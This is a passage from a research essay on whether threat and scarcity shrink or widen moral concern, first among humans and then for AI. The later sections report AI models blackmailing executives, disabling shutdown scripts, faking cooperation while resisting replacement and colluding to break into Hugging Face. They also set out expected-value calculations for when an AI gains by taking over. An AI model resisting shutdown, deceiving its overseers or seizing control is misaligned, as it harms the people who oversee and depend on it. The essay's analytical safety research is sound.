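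Anderson and colleagues take antisemitism as given and ask when it led to attacks. In their account, rulers normally had a selfish reason to protect Jews, because Jewish moneylenders provided credit and paid heavy taxes. After a bad harvest, hungry subjects might attack Jews, or a ruler short of money might seize their wealth. France readmitted Jews in 1315 on condition that they lend money and serve the crown's finances. Disastrous harvests followed, and in 1320 a popular movement called the Shepherds' Crusade attacked Jews in towns across the south. The king protected them where he could, but mobs massacred them where his authority was weak.

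Cold weather raised the risk of persecution about twice as much under weak states as under strong ones, and the connection disappeared after 1600. Anderson and colleagues attribute its disappearance partly to stronger states and better-connected markets, although many Jewish communities had also moved east by then. They found no evidence that legal limits on rulers' power protected Jews.

This is good evidence that scarcity can break down strategic tolerance. It is weaker evidence about moral inclusion, because medieval rulers had protected Jews mostly for their money. A society that had come to care about its minorities might behave differently under the same pressure.

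Scarcity can also turn people against members of their own community. Anderson and colleagues cite the economist Edward Miguel's finding that witch killings in Tanzania rose in years of extreme rainfall. Most victims were elderly women, often killed by relatives, so hostility to outsiders cannot be the whole explanation. A poor family may abandon its weakest members because it has too little to share. Good harvests can also lead to violence. Another study they cite found that Africa exported more slaves when the weather was favorable, probably because plentiful food made it cheaper to raid for captives.

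The best-known claim about economic shocks comes from the psychologists Carl Hovland and Robert Sears, who reported in 1940 that white mobs in the American South lynched more Black people when cotton prices fell and the economy weakened. They argued that people frustrated by hardship take it out on a vulnerable group, even if that group had nothing to do with the hardship.

Green, Glaser and Rich showed in *From Lynching to Gay Bashing* that this result was fragile. A 1988 reanalysis had found a correlation of about −0.42 between lynchings and an index of economic performance. It used the logarithm of the number of lynchings, which treats a fall from 50 to 25 the same as a fall from 10 to 5 and so gives more weight to the 1920s, when lynchings were rarer. The correlation shrank to −0.20 with the plain number of lynchings, and was no stronger than −0.17 with a standard measure of national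 income in place of the index.

Hovland and Sears's data also stopped in 1930, just as the Depression began. In 1931 income per person fell by 8.5 percent, and lynchings fell from 20 to 12. The next year income fell by another 15.4 percent and lynchings fell to 6. Green and colleagues also compared monthly unemployment with hate crimes in New York City over nine years and found no reliable connection. They suggest frustration fades quickly unless prominent politicians direct it at a target, which would fit Buchanan and Powell's emphasis on propaganda.

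Cotton prices mattered much more in some counties than in others, so national figures can miss local effects. *Lynchings, Labour and Cotton in the US South* (Christian, 2014) compared each cotton-growing county with itself over time. When the cotton price fell by one standard deviation, lynchings rose by between 0.095 and 0.16 standard deviations. The effect is small, but weather data give it some support, since lynchings also became more likely in the year after heavy May rains damaged the cotton crop.

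Christian attributes the pattern to competition for work. On this account, white workers used lynching to frighten off Black workers when cotton was cheap and jobs were scarce, so the killers gained something from the violence. More Black people left the places where mobs had killed more.

Another agricultural disaster had the opposite effect. The boll weevil, an insect that destroys cotton, spread across the South between 1892 and 1922. Feigenbaum, Mazumder and Smith (2020), in *When Coercive Economies Fail*, found that lynchings declined in the counties the weevil reached. They attribute this to Black workers leaving, which gave white elites who still needed labor a reason to treat the remaining workers less brutally. The two findings are consistent if violence depended on which side needed the other. When prices fell temporarily, Black workers became rivals for the available jobs, but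 when many left for good, those who stayed were harder to replace.

### Competition for jobs

*Public Attitudes Toward Immigration* (Hainmueller and Hopkins, 2014) reviewed about 100 studies from North America and western Europe and found little evidence that workers object most to immigrants with skills like their own, as they should if people exclude those who compete with them personally. Educated Americans were more favorable than others to both high-skilled and low-skilled immigrants, although the competition hypothesis predicts that they would oppose the high-skilled ones. A survey of workers in 12 American industries, from meatpacking to finance, found similar preferences in all of them. Hainmueller and Hopkins call the hypothesis "something of a zombie theory" because it has failed so often.

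They allow exceptions where the threat is unusually direct. American high-tech workers were 7 to 10 percentage points more opposed than other workers to extra visas for foreign high-tech workers, but fewer than 5 percent of American workers were in that sector. Bearce and Roosevelt reply that competition for jobs matters in some countries and is hidden in others. In their data, the gap in attitudes between more and less educated people is wider in countries with more immigrants and narrower in those with more trade protection.

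People care about what immigrants contribute to the country as a whole. In one experiment Hainmueller and Hopkins describe, Americans chose between hypothetical immigrants, and those with no plans to work were 33 percentage points less likely to win support than those with a job contract. *A Meta-Analysis of Attitudes Towards Migrants and Displaced Persons* (Weber, Stoop and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 118 experiments with 428,881 respondents in 53 countries. Respondents preferred migrants with education, language skills and professional jobs, but there was no clear evidence that they were protecting their own jobs. The meta-analysis also found a widespread bias against Muslims.

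Threat theories therefore explain the results better if the threat is to the group rather than the individual. But a preference for useful migrants doesn't look much like moral inclusion. Respondents also generally favored people fleeing war over those seeking work, which is better evidence of inclusion because a refugee's need is a reason to help for the refugee's sake.

Developing countries were an exception, since people there preferred economic migrants to forced ones. The luxury good hypothesis would predict this if poverty makes people give less weight to need. But most displaced people live in developing countries, so people there are also asked to do much more for them. A villager whose district already has 50,000 refugees may care about refugees as much as a Norwegian does and still prefer that the next arrival be an economic migrant.

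### Disease

The biologists Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill have proposed that infectious disease shapes how societies treat outsiders. According to their parasite-stress hypothesis, people who live among many parasites benefit from staying close to their own group. Strangers may carry unfamiliar germs, and customs about food and hygiene can protect people only if everyone follows them. Societies with more disease should therefore be more conformist, more loyal to kin and more wary of foreigners. In a 2008 study by Fincher, Thornhill and two psychologists, countries with more disease in their past tended to be less individualistic, with a correlation of about −0.7.

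A correlation across countries can mislead if the countries are not independent. Suppose a people with strong family loyalties settles a region with a lot of disease and later divides into ten nations. All ten will have strong family loyalties and a lot of disease. A researcher who counts them as ten separate cases has observed only one, and the disease may have had nothing to do with their customs. Neighboring countries create the same problem because they share a climate and adopt each other's customs.

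In *Parasites and politics* (2018), the biologist Lindell Bromham and colleagues corrected for shared ancestry and location, and the links between disease and authoritarianism or a lack of democracy became weak or disappeared. Some association with collectivism and religiosity remained, but disease predicted these traits no better than climate, population size or the number of local species did. High levels of disease may simply indicate that a country is in the tropics.

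Another problem is that collectivism is not the same as hostility to outsiders. The anthropologists Elizabeth Cashdan and Matthew Steele examined 186 mostly preindustrial societies and found that those with more disease taught children to be more obedient, but were not more xenophobic. Similarly, a survey of 30 countries led by the psychologist Joshua Tybur found that people who were more easily disgusted by signs of infection tended to be traditionalists, but that the link between disgust and support for some groups dominating others was less clear.

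Short-term evidence from the pandemic is also weak. In the American experiment that found an effect of economic threat, reading about the threat to health did not increase xenophobia. *Reductions in perceived COVID‐19 threat amid UK's mass public vaccination programme* found that people in Britain avoided outgroups less as vaccination made them feel safer, but it found no matching decline in prejudice.

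The Black Death, the worst epidemic in European history, did set off massacres. As it spread after 1347, people accused Jews of poisoning wells and destroyed hundreds of Jewish communities. But a later study by Johnson, Koyama and the economist Remi Jedwab found that persecution was less likely in towns where more people died of the plague, and in towns where Jews were important to the local economy. They argue that a town that had lost half its people needed to keep its lenders and traders. Fear of disease could make people look for someone to blame, but they were less likely to attack those they blamed if they needed them.

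### War

People who have lived through wartime violence often cooperate more. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), the economist Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed nearly 20 studies with data from more than 40 countries, including Sierra Leone, Uganda and Nepal. Years later, people whose families had suffered more violence were more likely to join community groups and to share with others in experimental games. In many of these places the violence was fairly indiscriminate, so the pattern is unlikely to have arisen only because fighters targeted people who were already cooperative.

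Fewer of the studies examined who benefited from this cooperation. Bauer and colleagues found some indication that it rose mainly within the group, but did not consider the question settled. In one of the clearest tests, some of the same researchers had earlier run sharing games in Georgia, shortly after its 2008 war with Russia, and in Sierra Leone, years after its civil war. People more affected by the fighting shared more equally with members of their own community, but not with people from farther away.

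This was true only of those who had experienced the war between the ages of about 7 and 20. That is the best evidence so far for the childhood version of Buchanan and Powell's theory, in which threat has lasting effects if it comes while moral capacities are developing. But the outsiders in these games were distant compatriots, not the enemy. The participants also treated these outsiders no worse than other people did, so the experience of war widened the gap by making them treat insiders better.

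War can also make people more generous to outsiders. In 2010 and 2011, more than 200,000 people fled from Ivory Coast into Liberia, which had recently been through a long civil war. The political scientists Alexandra Hartman and Benjamin Morse surveyed about 1,500 Liberians and found that those who had suffered violence hosted more refugees and were less biased against refugees of a different ethnicity or religion. Hartman and Morse think that having suffered violence made it easier for these Liberians to empathize. The hosting is evidence of how people behaved when helping was a real burden and the refugees, who had just lost everything, could offer little in return. But the Liberians were safe by then, so the result shows what people may do after a threat has passed, not during one.

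### When threat widens inclusion

Some threats lead the powerful to extend rights to people they had excluded. In *The Unsteady March* (1999), the political scientists Philip Klinkner and Rogers Smith argue that Black Americans have made major gains only when three conditions were met. First, the country was fighting, or had just fought, a large war that it could not win without them. Second, the kind of enemy it faced led its leaders to justify the war in terms of freedom and equality. Third, a protest movement pressed those leaders to live up to their words.

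About 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army during the Civil War, and slavery ended with the Union's victory. In 1941, as the United States prepared for war, the labor leader A. Philip Randolph threatened to bring tens of thousands of Black protesters to Washington, and President Roosevelt responded by banning discrimination in the defense industries. The Cold War gave later presidents a reason to worry about how segregation looked to Asian and African governments. American involvement in the First World War, by contrast, was short, and the hundreds of thousands of Black men who served came home to some of the worst racial violence of the century.

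During the Second World War, the United States treated the same minority very differently in two places. In 1942 the US government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, from the West Coast and confined them in camps. White farmers who competed with Japanese American growers had lobbied for their removal. Hawaii was much closer to Japan, which had just attacked it, so treatment there should have been harsher if danger alone had decided the policy. Yet the authorities in Hawaii detained fewer than 2,000 of roughly 158,000 Japanese Americans. Japanese Americans made up more than a third of the islands' population, and the economy and the military bases could not run without their labor. It also mattered that a commander in Hawaii resisted mass removal and that ships were scarce.

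The threat can also come from the excluded group itself. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote to prevent revolution. The poor would not have believed a promise of higher wages or lower taxes, they argue, because it would have been easier to take back than the vote. Workers can organize a revolt only at certain moments, such as during a slump, and once the moment has passed the elite has no more reason to keep its promise.

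Suppose, for example, that workers can revolt this year and would gain 60 if they did. The elite offers them 10 a year for ten years, which would total 100 if the elite kept its word. But the workers know the elite will pay only in years when they could revolt, and they expect to be able to revolt in one out of five later years. The promise is therefore worth 10 now plus an expected 2 in each of the next nine years, or 28 in total, so they would do better to revolt. If the elite instead gives them the vote, they can set taxes themselves and collect the 10 every year. They then get the full 100 and have no reason to revolt, and the elite loses less than it would in a revolution.

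If workers could revolt in four years out of five, the same promise would be worth 10 + 9 × 8, or 82, and the elite would not need to give up any power. A group that is always dangerous can therefore get payments instead of rights. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had Europe's strongest socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

The theory fits Britain's Reform Act of 1832 well. The prime minister, Earl Grey, openly presented the act as a way to avoid revolution, and the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that areas closer to the rural riots of 1830 were more likely to elect reformers the following year. The theory fits the Chartists less well. They demanded votes for all men and collected millions of signatures, but the government rejected their petitions and jailed many of their leaders, because it could defeat them.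 Threatening the powerful helps a group only if the powerful would lose more by suppressing it than by making concessions.

Scarcity can also give people a reason to make friends elsewhere. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner studied the Ju/'hoansi, foragers in the Kalahari Desert who exchange beads, arrows and other gifts with partners in camps up to 200 kilometers away. When food ran out in one community in 1974, about half its members went to stay with these partners. The arrangement works because rain there is patchy, so one camp may have plenty while another has nothing. If a drought hit every camp at once, no partner would have food to spare.

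Most of these partners were relatives, and all belonged to the same people, so they were outsiders only in a limited sense. Similar dangers can also lead to war. The anthropologists Carol and Melvin Ember compared 186 societies and found that those with a history of unpredictable natural disasters fought more often, while those with predictable shortages did not. They suggest that people who feared a sudden disaster took their neighbors' resources before it struck. Unpredictable shortage gives people a reason either to befriend their neighbors or to rob them, and the choice may depend partly on whether the neighbors can defend themselves.

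In all these cases of widening inclusion, the powerful needed something the outgroup could withhold. Soldiers could refuse to enlist or fight badly, workers could strike or riot, and a distant camp could turn hungry visitors away. Usefulness alone was not enough. Medieval Jews were very useful to their rulers, who could take their money by force and often did. Enslaved cotton workers were even more valuable to planters, who responded by guarding them. Outgroups did better when the powerful could not get what they wanted by force, or when members could leave, as Black Southerners did after the boll weevil arrived.

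People can lose rights they won this way when the need ends. After the Civil War, the Republican Party relied on Black voters to hold power in the South and protected their right to vote. By the 1890s it could win national elections without them, and it did little to stop the Southern states from disenfranchising them. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904.

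The gains of the 1940s lasted longer. The government began to act against discrimination during the war, although the political scientist Steven White found little sign in wartime surveys that white Americans' views on race were becoming more liberal overall. In 1942 about a third of white Americans thought that Black and white children should attend the same schools. By the early 1980s, after decades of protest, new laws and rising incomes, about 90 percent did.

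## Would an AI respond to threat and scarcity as humans do?

Buchanan and Powell's theory is about a response that evolved in early humans. No AI descends from them, so if an AI turned against humans under threat or scarcity, or grew kinder to them in safety, something other than biological inheritance would have to explain it.

### What could carry the response over to an AI

AIs may inherit human group psychology from the text they are trained on. A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, learns by predicting vast amounts of mostly human writing, which is full of loyalty to insiders and suspicion of outsiders. To predict what a frightened character will do next, the model has to reproduce these patterns, and they may then affect its own conduct. Such an AI might turn on humans when they seemed dangerous and relax once it had nothing to fear from them. If it seized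 power and was then safe, it could come to care about humans, much as Buchanan and Powell expect of people. It could also panic at a false alarm, or stay hostile long after the danger had passed.

A different AI might become just as hostile by calculation. Suppose its goal has nothing to do with humans, and humans can switch it off or are using electricity it needs. It could decide to disable them without anything like fear or group loyalty. If conditions improved after it gained power, it would stop fighting humans wherever fighting no longer served its goal, but it would have no reason to start caring about them. At best, it would tolerate them for strategic reasons, and it might stop once it no longer needed anything from them.

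Training might also fix how much an AI values humans, so that neither threat nor scarcity changes it. An AI firmly concerned for human welfare would stay concerned even while humans were trying to shut it down, and an indifferent AI would stay indifferent however abundant resources were. An AI with weak concern might protect humans only when this required little sacrifice, so its conduct could still vary with conditions, but its concern would not grow.

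Only inherited psychology offers a human-like path from safety to moral concern. More than one explanation can apply at once, because an AI with fixed values can also calculate how best to serve them. The explanations are also hard to tell apart in a short test. An agent that attacks a rival when food runs out may be imitating desperate people in novels, or it may have worked out that it will otherwise starve. Researchers can partly distinguish the explanations by checking whether behavior follows cues that don't affect the agent's interests, such as an arbitrary group name, and by comparing models that learned from similar text but had different training afterward.

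### Group loyalty in language models

Language models absorb human habits of talking about "us" and "them". Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and used another program to rate the tone. Among the 56 models that could continue from those words alone, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 percent higher after "They are". For human sentences from the web text used in training, the corresponding figures were 68 and 70 percent.

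Later training can weaken or strengthen this bias. Models trained further to suit users' preferences tended to show less of it. When the team trained a small model on posts by American partisans, its bias rose sharply. Filtering out the posts' positive sentences about the ingroup and negative ones about the outgroup before training left the bias near or below its original level. Removing the bias from a finished model may be harder. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) traced it to particular connections inside four older models, and found that interfering with those connections reduced the bias but also made the models much worse at ordinary language tasks.

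Speaking warmly about one's own group is far from mistreating outsiders, so other researchers have tested how models divide resources. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 64 agents, which are language models that act over a series of steps. All ran on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and played pupils in two arbitrary groups. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two other pupils, where 7 was neutral and lower numbers favored the first pupil. When only the first pupil was from the agent's own group, the average choice was between 2.8 and 4.7, depending on how much the outsider stood to lose. When both pupils came from the same group, it was close to 7. The favoritism vanished when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned a norm about how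 to treat humans that overrode its group bias.

The agents in that experiment gave up nothing by favoring their group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) found much less favoritism when agents had something to give up. The agents ran on 15 OpenAI models and three Anthropic models and were placed in small societies with meaningless team names. When an agent divided ten points between a teammate and an outsider and could keep none, the team name alone typically produced a gap of about 6 points in the models that responded to it. When the agent could keep points for itself, the gap fell to about 2.

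Experience then mattered more than the name. After ten rounds of play, the gap grew by a further 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Chen also gave agents invented histories. In all 15 models, agents that read about teams treating everyone equally showed almost no favoritism, and agents that read about their own teammates favoring the other side began to favor it too.

Chen concludes that the agents copy the behavior they have observed in their group. People also do this, but Buchanan and Powell describe a different response. The experiment involved no danger. If Chen is right, a safer world would make these agents more inclusive only after those around them became more inclusive.

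Some recent models showed almost no favoritism. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after live play. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also split them about evenly, though the older Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. But Astra reacted strongly to an invented history of polarized teams, so its fairness in ordinary play doesn't mean it would be fair in a bitterly divided society.

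An AI with group loyalties would also need some idea of which group it belonged to, and that idea is easy to change. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match their own names and competitors' names with good and bad words. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o gave nearly all the good words to GPT. It showed no preference for GPT when the researchers used an interface that didn't indicate which model it was. It favored GPT when they told it that it was ChatGPT, and Gemini when they told it that it was Google's Gemini.

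The models may only have been playing the part they had been given. Lehr and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to be neutral, which left Gemini's bias unchanged. That is some evidence against role-play, but a model could also be playing a biased character who has been told to be fair. Either way, a loyalty to whatever name appears in the instructions is very unlike one that evolved to keep an animal alive. Developers might therefore be able to get an AI to count humans as part of its own group, but someone else might be able to undo this.

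### AI prose and AI authors

Some experiments seem to show that models favor AI over humans. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five models choose between pairs of descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. The models preferred GPT-4's description 89 percent of the time, while human judges preferred it 36 percent of the time. The difference was smaller for scientific papers (78 against 61 percent) and films (70 against 58 percent). There were only 13 human judges, and the models are now several generations old. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI assistants might discriminate against people who write without AI.

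This would disadvantage those people, but it need not involve loyalty. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed 21,828 of the choices and found that models picked their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general tastes would predict, which could be chance. The data would probably have revealed a difference of 3.4 points or more. All five models liked GPT-4's product descriptions, so they seem to share a taste in prose.

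When passages carry author labels, models have instead favored the ones labeled as human-written. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) gave 13 models pairs of passages that told the same story in a particular style, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4. Asked which passage matched the style better, the models chose GPT-4's 49 percent of the time without labels, 30 percent with correct labels and 64 percent with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels therefore shifted the models' choices by 34 points, two and a half times the shift among 556 human participants.

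If these models were loyal to AI as a group, they should have favored art labeled as AI-made. Instead, they appear to have picked up a human prejudice against machine-made art. This supports the idea that models inherit attitudes from text, but here the outgroup is AI. Humans wrote most of that text, and "we" in it usually means humans.

### Scarcity in simulated worlds

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested how agents behave when resources run out. In its simulated world, agents used up energy, gathered more from the landscape and died when they had none left. Their instructions did not tell them to survive. In larger groups with plenty of energy, agents running on some models often shared it. In the scarcity test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each, enough for 20 steps of standing still, and there was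 no more energy anywhere. Either could kill the other and take its energy. The table gives the results for six of the eight models, including what happened when the instructions called the situation a game.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked in "game" | Shared in "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
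| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4o shared when energy was plentiful and killed when it was not, which seems to fit the luxury good hypothesis. But the percentages and averages imply only six trials in each condition, so GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials by default and in one of six when the instructions mentioned a game. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

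The models all learned from broadly similar human writing, yet in the same situation Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away and GPT-4o usually killed other agents. Human text alone therefore doesn't determine how a model responds to scarcity. The companies' later training is probably one reason for the difference, although the experiment can't isolate its effect. The experiment also pitted AI agents only against each other, so it doesn't show how they would have treated a human.

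Other simulations found less dramatic effects. *The Energy Society* (2026) halved the number of jobs available to agents that had to earn energy. The larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, but three small ones stayed active throughout, so scarcity did not make survival harder for every model. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that trading agents had 58 percent higher odds of sending a misaligned message, such as a misstatement, when their stock was low. On a measure based on three AI judges, the increase was only 10 percent and indistinguishable from zero. Even if the effect is real, the agents may have been trying to get supplies dishonestly, or just not checking their facts when they were busy.

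### Models that face replacement

Experiments that threaten the AI itself have had more alarming results. In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 models in charge of email at a simulated company. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes one test in which the model discovered that an executive planned to shut it down later that day. Some of the models threatened to reveal the executive's affair unless he called off the shutdown. Rules against such behavior made blackmail less common but did not prevent it.

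These situations are very contrived. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes one in a similar test. An AI called Alex learns that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. The new technology chief has sole authority over the wipe and the only keycard to the server room, the other leaders are all in meetings, and four emails suggest he is having an affair. Anyone familiar with thrillers can guess that Alex is supposed to blackmail him, and language models are trained on thousands of thrillers.

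Whether a model treats such a story as real seems to affect its behavior. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was a test. The researchers did not assign models to one view or the other, so something else could have affected both what the model said and what it did. The figures are still a reason not to assume that a model that behaves well in a test would also behave well outside it.

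Simpler tests suggest that some resistance to shutdown comes from pursuing a task. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that the research group Palisade found OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it was not instructed to allow the shutdown. When it was, it still interfered in 7 of 100. An agent desperate to survive would probably not give in so easily. However, Palisade also found that models resisted more when they were told they would never run again.

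*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios. In each, a simulated human asked an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. In 26.4 percent of runs, the agent tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the human needed. In 43 percent of those runs, the agent seemed to cooperate in conversation, but the record of its actions showed that it never took the step it had promised or claimed to take.

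Agents were less likely to resist when they had less to lose, blocking the outcome in 24 percent of runs when it was deletion and 12 percent when it was a restriction. Resistance was most common, at 69 percent, when the human wanted the agent to give up access or computing power. Either human-like fear or calculation could explain these results, though the resistance over computing power fits calculation particularly well, because computing power helps with almost any task.

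Zhang and colleagues say the incentive comes from having an objective and requires no survival instinct. They cite a mathematical result by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues. To illustrate, suppose an agent can bring about any one of ten outcomes, one of which is its own shutdown, and its goal is equally likely to favor each. In nine cases out of ten, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. But developers don't pick goals at random, and their choices may have a large effect. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted in 64 percent of runs, and its later Gemini 4 Argon in 4 percent. Google may have trained the resistance out of the newer model, or the newer model may be better at recognizing a test.

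In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation did real damage when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The following month, the evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This motive doesn't fit survival or a desire for resources very well.

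The simplest explanation is that training had rewarded high scores and the agents were looking for ways to get them. If so, they harmed Hugging Face because they were pursuing a trained goal and gave the company's interests too little weight to stop. Fear and scarcity don't seem to have caused their behavior, so making the agents more secure or giving them more resources would probably not have made them more considerate.

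### Would competition favor selfish AIs?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks worries that even if developers give AIs good values, competition will erode those values. He points out that natural selection can act on nonliving things too, as long as variants differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AIs meet these conditions because companies keep copying and adapting whatever works best. He calls an AI selfish if its behavior helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

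Suppose one company instructs its AI never to break the law, and a rival instructs its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI can do everything the law-abiding one can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and unlikely to be detected. It will tend to make more money, so other companies will copy the rival's approach.

Hendrycks argues that the forces that made humans cooperative would not protect humans from AIs. Reciprocity would protect humans only while they had something to offer. Favoritism toward kin would lead AIs to help other AIs, which would be closer kin to them than humans are. Competition between groups would favor groups that excluded humans once humans no longer contributed.

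He also doubts that AIs would reason their way to including humans, as Singer's expanding circle might suggest. That would protect us only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for humans, and AIs acted on them. Even a sincerely moral AI could be dangerous. One that wanted to maximize total pleasure might decide that humans take up too much space and energy, and replace them with machines that feel more pleasure.

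The main reply is that developers, unlike nature, choose what training rewards. Suppose selfish AIs start out as 1 percent of the population and spread 10 percent faster than the others in each generation. They will be in the majority after 49 generations. But in this example, even fairly poor screening would prevent that, because the selfish AIs' share will shrink if developers detect and discard more than about 9 percent of them in each generation.

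That assumes that all developers screen their AIs and that selfish AIs don't become good at hiding their selfishness. Hendrycks doubts that we can rely on either, because a company that skips screening can gain an advantage over its rivals, and deception is one of the traits he expects competition to favor. Rewards can also reinforce behavior that developers didn't intend. In one boat-racing game, an AI was supposed to finish the course quickly, but it got a higher score by circling to hit the same three targets, while crashing into other boats and catching fire. Hendrycks regards careful design of training objectives as one of several partial safeguards.

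Selection doesn't always favor selfishness, either. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated hunter-gatherers using language-model agents, each told to care about itself alone, its relatives, others who reciprocated, or everyone. Over 20 runs, selfish agents did badly, while those who reciprocated and those who cared about everyone survived most reliably. But these agents could hunt better together, so they had good reason to want cooperative neighbors. The result is therefore a reason to hope for peace among AIs of similar power, but a much weaker reason to hope for peace between AIs and humans who have nothing to contribute, the case that worries Hendrycks.

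If Hendrycks is right, misaligned AIs that seized effectively all power from humans might still not be secure enough for their concern for outgroups to grow. They could go on competing with one another, and any that spent resources on humans would be at a disadvantage. A single AI, or a group of AIs that could keep their agreements, might end the competition. Selection would then stop, but the winners would still have whatever values had helped them win.

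### Kindness with human boundaries

Some people hope that an AI trained on human writing would pick up at least a little kindness, enough to spare humans even if its developers failed in other ways. One objection is that it would also learn the limits humans put on their kindness. Human writing includes defenses of slavery as well as abolitionist pamphlets, and the Nazis restricted even the Golden Rule to their own group. An AI could learn to be very kind to its own group and still exclude humans from it.

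On the Moral Expansiveness Scale, Americans put family and friends near the maximum and chickens far below them. An AI that copied this pattern exactly would treat humans very well if it ranked them with family, but might make them miserable if it ranked them with chickens. Knowing that the AI had learned human kindness would not tell us where it ranked humans.

Some evidence suggests that humans would start in a good position. The models in Haverals and Martin's study favored human authors, and Wang and colleagues' agents dropped their group bias when the outsiders were human. But Lehr and colleagues used a single line of instructions to change which name a model favored, and Chen's agents adopted whatever bias they saw in their teammates. An AI that worked mostly with other AIs, or fought alongside them against humans, might come to treat AIs as "us". If it then looked to human history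 to see how the powerful treat weaker beings they find useful, it would find plantations and factory farms as well as nature reserves.

Developers could try to train these boundaries away, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that training can at least weaken them. Ideally, the AI's concern for humans would then survive any threat or shortage. But concern that did not shrink in danger would probably not grow in safety either, so if the AI ended up indifferent to humans by mistake, safety and abundance would not make it care about them.

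## What would follow if an AI treated humans as a security threat?

An AI might act against humans because of what they could do to it, even if it wanted nothing they own. A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended, would have good reason to stop humans from shutting it down or retraining it to pursue different goals, since either would keep it from achieving its current ones. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Nate Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligent AI could build a second, which could rival the first even if humans alone could not. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring people closely enough to stop them from building one.

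Much of the hostility that Buchanan and Powell describe rests on false beliefs about dangerous outsiders. An AI that feared humans would be largely right, since developers do shut down and retrain AIs. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein explain why even a partly misaligned AI should expect such treatment. An AI whose goals overlap 40 percent with its owner's is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap 80 percent. The law lets the owner delete the old AI, and if it resisted, the police and the government would side with the owner. The AI would therefore have a reason to disempower people in general, not just the company that made it.

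Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when such an AI would gain by attacking. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 at each step of its work and counts each step's reward as worth 1 percent less than the one before. At each step there is a 1 percent chance that humans will shut it down for good. If it cooperates, its expected reward is

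1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.

If it spends the first step taking over and then works undisturbed, its reward is

0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99,

minus whatever the takeover costs it. It should therefore attack if the cost is below about 49. If the chance of a shutdown falls to 0.1 percent, cooperating is worth about 91, and the AI should attack only if the cost is below about 8. If humans would never shut it down, cooperating is worth 100 and attacking never pays. An AI without any emotions could thus become less hostile as it became safer, simply because it had less to gain from a fight.

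The calculation assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so it overstates the incentive to attack for an AI that might fail. But Saklakov also points out that humans can do the same calculation. If they conclude that the AI would lose nothing by attacking, they have a reason to shut it down first, which is the outcome the AI would be attacking to prevent.

### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

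Two sides with a reason to fight may still avoid war, because even the winner loses something by fighting. *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025) uses a standard model from political science, in which two sides can either fight over resources or agree to divide them. Suppose the resources are worth 100, the AI has a 60 percent chance of winning them all, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the AI and 40 − 10 = 30 to humans. Any split that gives the AI between 50 and 70 is better than war for both sides. The range is 20 wide because the two sides would lose a total of 20 by fighting.

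Goldstein discusses three causes of war that he expects to be especially strong between humans and AIs: disagreement about who would win, shifts in power, and a lack of shared limits on the fighting.

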